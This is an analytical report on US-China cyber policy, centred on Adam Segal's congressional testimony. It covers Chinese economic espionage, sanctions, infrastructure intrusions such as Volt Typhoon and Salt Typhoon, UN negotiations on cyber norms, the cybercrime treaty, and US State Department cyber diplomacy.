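Dakota Cary, a researcher at Georgetown University, studied the Chinese universities that train and assist state hackers. Cary (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argued that export controls would not slow the hacking, since most hackers need only a computer, an internet connection and training. He still favored restricting some universities, such as Shanghai Jiao Tong, because this could hold back other departments that need advanced American equipment. His argument is compatible with Segal's proposal,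 which targeted those who use stolen technology more than those who steal it.

### Who benefits from the theft?

The government has to know which companies benefit from the theft before it can punish them. Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler asked whether the government had a catalog of stolen intellectual property. Segal said he had heard of one intelligence study, which apparently was not very good and never came out. He added that indictments sometimes identify the hacker but rarely the beneficiary.

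The only hacking case Segal offered was Su Bin's. Su helped steal designs for American military transport planes, which is closer to political than commercial espionage under Washington's own distinction. Segal also mentioned American Superconductor, whose Chinese customer used its stolen software to build a competing product, but an insider rather than a hacker had taken the software.

Several commissioners thought this problem was partly legal. Derek Scissors said that U.S. Steel had tried to block imports of Chinese products and had faced an impossible standard of proof. Michael Wessel explained that the evidence came from law enforcement and intelligence agencies, which limited its use in a trade case. Segal suggested that private security companies might supply evidence instead. Aaron Friedberg wondered why it mattered whether a theft involved hacking if a Chinese product was identical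 to an American one.

Friedberg's approach would be easier to apply, but companies can make similar products without stealing. More legal authority would not solve the problem of evidence either. The 2015 executive order already allowed sanctions on those who profited from cyber theft, and a law enacted in January 2023 required sanctions on foreigners who knowingly benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. To use either one, the government has to identify who benefited and be willing to reveal how it found out.

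### Segal's concession

Near the end of the hearing, Carolyn Bartholomew asked what consequences would dissuade China from even trying to steal trade secrets. "I don't think we're ever going to dissuade them," Segal replied. He said that export controls had seriously damaged the Chinese company Huawei, so the United States could clearly inflict pain, but China had gained so much from theft that "there's no way we can do it at scale". He said the remaining options were to disrupt the hackers or make stealing much harder.

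This concession does not undermine the first and third parts of his program, since neither requires Beijing to change its mind. Sanctions on beneficiaries could still keep a copied product out of the American market or stop a particular company from profiting, but by Segal's own account they would not persuade the Chinese government to stop hacking.

Sanctions may encourage more hacking. If Segal's second explanation for the return of hacking is right, American trade restrictions gave China a reason to abandon the 2015 agreement, and more restrictions would leave it with less to lose by hacking. The threat of sanctions produced that agreement when Xi wanted to protect an upcoming summit. Threatening sanctions before a deadline may therefore have worked better than keeping them in place permanently.

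In its November 2022 annual report, the Commission put more emphasis on defense. It asked Congress to define the country's most important infrastructure in law and require its operators to strengthen their security, with federal help for smaller ones. When he testified beside Segal, Neil Jenkins of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, had endorsed a similar proposal from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a separate body Congress had created to study cyber strategy. The annual report also addressed Segal's concern about organizations that could not pay for their own defenses, but its plan would protect power companies and water utilities more than start-ups with valuable secrets.

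### AI companies as targets

Segal's warning about AI start-ups was right about the technology, but there is less evidence so far about small companies. In January 2026 a jury in California convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing systems while he built ties with companies in China. A headline in FDD's *Cyber-Enabled Economic Warfare* describes the case as the Justice Department's "first successful prosecution of Chinese AI-related economic espionage". Google is a large company, and Ding did not need to hack into it because he worked there.

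Customers can acquire an AI model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. This method, called distillation, does not require breaking into a laboratory and copying the model itself. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service.

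Neither case disproves Segal's warning, because a small company without security staff may never notice a theft, let alone report one. But the better network defenses he proposes for start-ups would not stop an employee with a valid password or a customer with a false name. Stronger counterintelligence, which he also recommends, is better suited to Ding's case, and the other case calls for checks on who is using a model.

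### From trade secrets to infrastructure

In 2022 Segal mentioned only briefly that Chinese hackers had mapped American pipelines, power grids and transport systems for possible wartime attacks. Schneider thought China might hold back from such attacks, for fear of escalation and because its own infrastructure was vulnerable. In May 2023 the U.S. government issued a formal warning about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed campaign that had penetrated American infrastructure. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) suggests that historians will see this warning as the moment when Washington sounded the alarm. Schneider may still be right, since China could gain access to a power grid without choosing to shut it down.

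A second campaign, Salt Typhoon, got into American telephone networks. Two years later, the United States still could not be confident it had removed the hackers, according to *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States in Cyberspace*, published in May 2026 by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Segal and his CFR colleagues Ferren and Doshi, is mainly about infrastructure. They still treat economic espionage as a lasting problem, but they consider China's access to civilian infrastructure a new and particularly dangerous threat. They write that China is keeping dormant access to water, energy, transport and telephone systems to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a conflict. AI adds urgency because it can find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them, although it can also help defenders repair software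 on a large scale.

Their recommendations rely much less on voluntary cooperation than Segal's did in 2011:

- **Visibility.** Large technology providers should have to share information about threats, and the government should put sensors on the systems that control physical infrastructure.
- **Costs.** The United States should direct its offensive operations at Chinese campaigns and the networks that support them, seek more court orders to take those networks down, and prepare sanctions, export controls and joint measures with allies.
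- **Resilience.** Technology companies should be liable for selling insecure products, and critical sectors should have to meet minimum security standards.
- **Federal capacity.** The government should restore and then expand its ability to carry out the other measures.

The report also revises Segal's earlier confidence in disruption. Matthew Ferren and colleagues find that American offensive operations have interrupted individual campaigns but have "not meaningfully degraded Beijing's capacity". Ferren went further in an earlier article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, arguing that cyber operations could not substantially diminish China's campaigns and criticizing the administration for cutting defense offices while promising more offense. In *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From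 China*, his summary of the joint report for the Council, Segal gives disruption the smaller purpose of gaining time for reforms at home.

Court-ordered takedowns are the clearest example of what disruption can do. In 2024 the authorities disabled a Chinese network of thousands of infected devices, and in 2025 they removed malware from more than 4,000 American computers. In August 2026 they seized platforms that Chinese hackers had used against NASA, the Federal Reserve and other targets. Jones (2026) reported in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* that this last hacking campaign had gone on for years. Each takedown removed tools that the hackers were using, but the authorities needed another one a year or so later, which suggests that the hackers can replace their tools quickly.

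Penalties have been harder to sustain. An essay on Just Security in December 2025 criticized Washington for backing away from sanctions after a major Chinese hacking campaign, and asked why allies with less leverage should confront Beijing if the United States would not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Redlines and China* says penalties are hard to sustain because governments need the same sanctions and travel bans for many other disputes. Segal's summary also warns that some of the report's eighteen recommendations carry a real risk of Chinese retaliation. Segal criticized President Trump for weakening any deterrent message by equating the two countries' hacking. After meeting Xi in May 2026, Trump told reporters that he had said to Xi, "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about".

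## Who sets the rules for the internet and for cyber conflict

Besides their dispute over trade secrets, Washington and Beijing want different rules on how far a government may control the internet at home and what states may do to each other's networks. Segal wrote to the Commission about internet control in March 2020 and about the law of cyber conflict in February 2022.

### China's goals and methods

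In a 2018 essay for Foreign Affairs, Segal wrote that China's leaders had four goals. They wanted an internet that helped the economy but that opponents of the Communist Party could not use to organize. They also wanted to depend less on foreign technology, protect Chinese networks from attack, and persuade other countries to accept cyber sovereignty. In his March 2020 statement, Segal described how Beijing was pursuing its ambitions through domestic law, diplomacy, exports and technical standards.

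China's central law in this area is the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal data in the country. Later rules require companies and researchers there to report software flaws to the government before telling the public. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in its 2022 annual report that China plays by "a different set of rules", partly because of this reporting requirement. Dakota Cary had warned at that year's hearing that the requirement lets the state use the flaws for hacking.

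China and Russia proposed an international code of conduct to the United Nations in 2011 and again, with their Central Asian partners, in 2015. Segal later told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the two governments cooperated far more on controlling the internet than on hacking. They had signed a cyber "non-aggression" pact in 2015, but Chinese hackers then targeted Russian defense companies.

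The exports were part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of loans and construction projects abroad. Huawei said in February 2020 that it had 91 commercial contracts for 5G networks, 47 of them in Europe. It had about 28 percent of the world market for telecommunications equipment in 2019, according to the research firm Dell'Oro. In a 2019 index, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, found that Chinese companies were supplying AI surveillance technology, such as facial recognition, to 63 countries.

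Technical standards are shared specifications that let products from different companies work together. By early 2020 Zhao Houlin, a Chinese engineer, was running the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Shu Yinbiao, the chairman of a Chinese power company, had just become president of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment.

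### From equipment to influence

Segal expected these exports to help Chinese intelligence. American agencies had gained a great deal from the world's reliance on American technology, and he reasoned that Beijing would gain the same advantage if other countries came to rely on Chinese technology. This advantage was a forecast, whereas the laws, contracts and official posts were a matter of record in 2020.

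There was some evidence that China spied through equipment it supplied to other countries. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built, were sending data to Shanghai every night. China and Huawei denied any spying. But when Segal was asked at the 2022 hearing about Chinese components in American government equipment, he said attacks of that kind were difficult because Chinese intelligence would have to be sure that a particular device reached a particular place. He also said China's hackers were "getting in so easily in all the other ways". The Salt Typhoon hackers later supported his point when they broke into networks partly through known flaws in equipment from Cisco, an American company.

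Chinese equipment could still be useful to Beijing, since a government that can pressure the supplier may not need to hack into it. Jacquelyn Schneider was more worried than Segal about tampered parts in weapons, where a single flaw might affect a whole fleet of aircraft.

Sales are weaker evidence that other governments are adopting China's political model, since a city may buy Huawei cameras simply because they are cheap. In Carnegie's index, American companies also sold AI surveillance technology in 32 countries, and about half of advanced democracies used such systems.

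### Do seats in standards bodies matter?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked its 2020 witnesses which standards should worry Congress most. In his published written answers, Segal named AI standards, particularly the work of SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Companies that get their methods into a standard early can have an advantage over competitors that must redesign their products.

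Naomi Wilson, who represented American technology companies, argued that expertise, consistent contributions and market adoption matter more in setting standards than the number of participants from a country. She said a standard that nobody uses gives its sponsor little power. She also opposed a separate set of standards for democracies, which would make it harder to sell the same product everywhere.

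Ray Bowen, an analyst at the research firm Pointe Bello, was more concerned with the military uses of standards. Chinese policy encourages people from the defense industry to help write standards, so that civilian equipment in China and abroad can also serve the armed forces. Bowen relied largely on Chinese plans, which are better evidence of what China intends than of what it has achieved.

Segal was cautious about a Financial Times report that Huawei and its partners were proposing a "new IP" at the ITU to replace the basic rules by which computers exchange data. Critics feared it would make central control of the internet easier. Segal had not seen the proposal, but he sympathized with the scholar Milton Mueller, who considered it closer to publicity than to a working standard. Abandoning rules that the whole world already uses would also hurt Chinese companies.

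Official posts can change hands, too. In 2022 the ITU's members elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to succeed Zhao.

### The Chinese and American cases

China bases its argument for cyber sovereignty on equality among states. It says that every country has its own history and conditions, so none should invoke universal values to interfere with another's choices. Nadège Rolland, another of the 2020 witnesses, traced this reasoning to a fear that liberal values threaten the Communist Party's survival. That fear may well explain why Beijing makes the argument, but governments without it can also find the argument attractive.

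Many democracies now want more control over what appears online. When the Commission asked whether Western calls to moderate content looked like the Chinese and Russian position, Segal could not name a case in which anyone had confused them. But he saw a resemblance in the underlying idea, which he thought was now widely accepted, that governments must play a large part in keeping the internet compatible with a society's values. This resemblance makes it harder for Washington to object to the principle of cyber sovereignty and easier for Beijing to present censorship as ordinary regulation. The two positions still differ in what governments suppress and in whether courts and voters can stop them.

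China accepts that international law applies to cyber conflict but resists spelling out how. It objects especially to discussing the laws on when states may use force and how they must fight. In October 2021 its foreign ministry warned against "turning cyberspace into a new battlefield". If diplomats agree on which cyberattacks justify self-defense, a powerful state could cite that agreement when it retaliates, perhaps on disputed evidence about who attacked it. China and Russia would prefer a new binding treaty, arguing that cyberspace differs too much from older domains of conflict.

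The United States argues that existing law already covers self-defense, the use of force and the conduct of war, and that states should explain how they interpret it. It considers a new treaty unworkable and unenforceable. The laws of war also protect civilians, and declining to discuss them does not prevent attacks on targets such as a hospital's computers.

China and the United States also disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule, a narrower dispute with more practical weight. China says it is, so even a cyber operation with small effects on another state's territory breaks the law. The United States calls it a principle that does not prohibit every such operation, which leaves room for persistent engagement on foreign networks. France and the Netherlands, both American allies, are closer to China on this point. But China's own intrusions into American infrastructure would be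 unlawful under the rule it defends.

### The United Nations talks

Segal's 2022 statement follows these arguments through a series of UN committees. The Group of Governmental Experts, a small body of selected countries, first met in 2004. In 2013 its fifteen members, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that international law and the UN Charter apply to cyberspace. American officials took this to include the laws of war, while Chinese officials stressed the Charter's protection of state authority and its ban on interference.

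In 2015 the group endorsed norms that Washington had promoted. Under these norms, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime or attack computer emergency response teams, and they should help each other when asked. China and Russia blocked a reference to Article 51 of the UN Charter, on self-defense, and secured a sentence saying that states should substantiate their accusations. The infrastructure norm prohibits damage, so a government could claim to respect it while keeping the kind of dormant access that Volt Typhoon's hackers had.

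The next round of UN talks failed in 2017. Cuba's representative publicly opposed language on self-defense and countermeasures, and Segal suspected that China and Russia had encouraged him. Russia then won approval for a separate Open-Ended Working Group, which any UN member could join, while the United States kept the expert group going.

The chairs of the two groups coordinated closely, despite widespread fears that the groups would produce competing norms. In 2021 the working group reaffirmed the 2015 norms but left out international humanitarian law, the part of the law of war that protects civilians. The expert group mentioned that law in its report two months later, with Chinese and Russian agreement, but added that this did not encourage conflict. China's resistance was therefore not absolute. Segal nevertheless concluded that the UN process did more to define acceptable behavior among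 allies than to restrain adversaries.

*Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Lopez Conte, 2026) covers the second working group, which ran from 2021 to 2025. Its members agreed in July 2025 to set up a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. This partly satisfies Russia, which asked the UN in 2018 to consider a regular forum, but it is not the binding treaty that Russia and China want.

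The Global Mechanism held its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. According to a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, titled *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, the chair confirmed Australia and Egypt as leaders of a group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as leaders of a group on helping countries protect it. Much of the disagreement was procedural. Nicaragua and Venezuela questioned how the chair had chosen the groups' leaders, and other states complained about objections that kept outside organizations from taking part.

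States are no closer to settling how international law applies in cyberspace. Washington's approach depends on states explaining their views, but only 37 have published them, according to Khotcholava (2026) in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*.

### The cybercrime treaty

Russia has had more success with a treaty on cybercrime, which covers offenses such as hacking and fraud rather than the conduct of states. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 72 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including China but not the United States. A year later, a Russian official put the number of signatories at 95, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026). The treaty will take effect once forty countries have ratified it.

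The Biden administration had supported the treaty's text at the UN. In *Shaping the Future of Cyber Diplomacy*, her 2025 FDD testimony to a House subcommittee, Annie Fixler called the treaty disastrous. She said it reflected Russian and Chinese views of state control and would not stop malicious activity. She blamed the choice of an American negotiator from the State Department's law enforcement bureau who lacked cybersecurity expertise.

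However, the treaty is narrower than Russia wanted. Russia had asked for one against "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, and plans to ratify the final version with reservations. American participation may have helped to keep those offenses out. The remaining danger is that governments could misuse the treaty's powers to collect and share evidence.

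Governments are still disputing details of the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on rules for the treaty's future meetings, mainly because they disagreed over access for civil society groups. They will meet again in January 2027 and consider negotiating an additional protocol. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) sees this as a new opening for Russia's efforts to control information.

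### Talks between cyber operators

Segal wanted Washington to stay in the UN talks but give priority to direct talks with China's military hackers. Neither side knew what the other would treat as an act of war, so a cyber incident might lead to armed conflict. He was especially concerned about attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. Operators from both sides could explain their doctrine, name contacts for a crisis and exchange information during an incident.

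Earlier talks seldom included the right people. Cyber issues came up at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which met eight times between 2009 and 2016, but diplomats did most of the talking, and the PLA sent officers from its foreign affairs office. In 2014 the Pentagon briefed Chinese officers on its doctrine for offensive cyber operations, hoping to show restraint, but the PLA did not reciprocate. Beijing canceled a military dialogue on cyber issues that May to protest the indictment of five of its officers. Presidents Obama and Xi set up another expert group in 2015, which met once.

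Segal thought Washington wanted these talks more than Beijing did, which let China offer or withdraw them as a bargaining chip. Commissioner Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official, had seen the same thing in talks on safety at sea, where Chinese officers read scripted statements under close supervision. He asked why cyber talks would go any better. Segal said he had made the recommendation "with the expectation that it would probably fail".

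Segal argued for trying anyway because the risk was serious and Chinese thinking might have changed. Schneider had testified that around 2013 or 2014 China stopped regarding the United States as much more vulnerable to cyberattack than itself. A country that fears such attacks has a reason to limit them, even if it doesn't accept American norms. Segal added that Washington should be ready to walk away if the PLA again sent the wrong people.

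Military relations then got worse. China suspended several defense dialogues in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and in November 2023 the two presidents agreed to resume them. The Wall Street Journal reported that at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva, a Chinese official indirectly linked the hacking of American infrastructure to American support for Taiwan. FDD interprets the remark as a warning that Chinese hackers are prepared to cause panic in the United States. Washington learned something about Chinese intentions from the diplomat's hint, but it would learn much more if Chinese operators explained their doctrine.

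In November 2025 the U.S. and Chinese defense chiefs agreed to set up new military channels to prevent incidents from escalating. The UN also keeps a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, which covers part of what Segal proposed. Neither requires the PLA to include its hackers in talks.

### What became of his 2020 recommendations

Segal's most specific recommendation in March 2020 was to create a State Department bureau for cyberspace and emerging technology, with a Senate-confirmed head. The department opened its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022, and Congress wrote it into law that December. Segal worked there as a senior adviser from April 2023 to June 2024.

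The bureau could act quickly. In November 2024 it helped Costa Rica's largest oil refinery recover from a ransomware attack in ten days and for less than $500,000, according to FDD. It had less control over money and negotiations handled elsewhere in the department, as with the cybercrime treaty.

In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio proposed dividing up the work of the State Department's cyber bureau. William Keating, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that reviewed the plan, said economic policy would go to the department's economic branch and security to a new bureau for emerging threats. His remarks are in *Shaping the Future of Cyber Diplomacy* (2025), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's record of the hearing where Fixler testified. The department went ahead with its wider reorganization in July 2025 and laid off more than 1,300 people, including cyber staff.

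Segal had opposed putting this work under the economic branch. He preferred the under secretary for political affairs, so that technical and economic concerns would not crowd out human rights. Fixler also opposed the economic branch but wanted the bureau to report to the under secretary for arms control. Both thought one office should handle the whole subject, an idea the 2025 plan abandoned.

His other proposals had mixed results:

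- **Loans for alternatives to Huawei.** Congress created a fund for secure communications abroad in 2022, and the cyber bureau spent its share on undersea cables. Fixler warned in 2025 that freezes in foreign aid could derail such projects. Huawei was still the world's largest supplier of telecommunications equipment in 2024.
- **Research centers for 5G and 6G.** The National Science Foundation started a joint program with companies and the Pentagon in 2021. It paid for dozens of separate university projects more than for large permanent centers.
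- **A federal study of standards.** Congress ordered one on China's influence in January 2021, and the White House published a national standards strategy in May 2023. The strategy kept companies in the lead, much as Wilson had advised.
- **Common rules for data flows.** The United States and the European Union agreed on a framework for transferring personal data in July 2023. Three months later Washington withdrew its support for broader rules at the World Trade Organization, and since April 2025 it has restricted sales of sensitive personal data to China.

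Segal had also suggested working through the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about thirty governments that supports an open internet. He criticized Washington's approach at the UN as "essentially reactive" because the United States warned countries about Chinese and Russian proposals without helping them deal with online threats. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the coalition, along with the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which coordinates such help.
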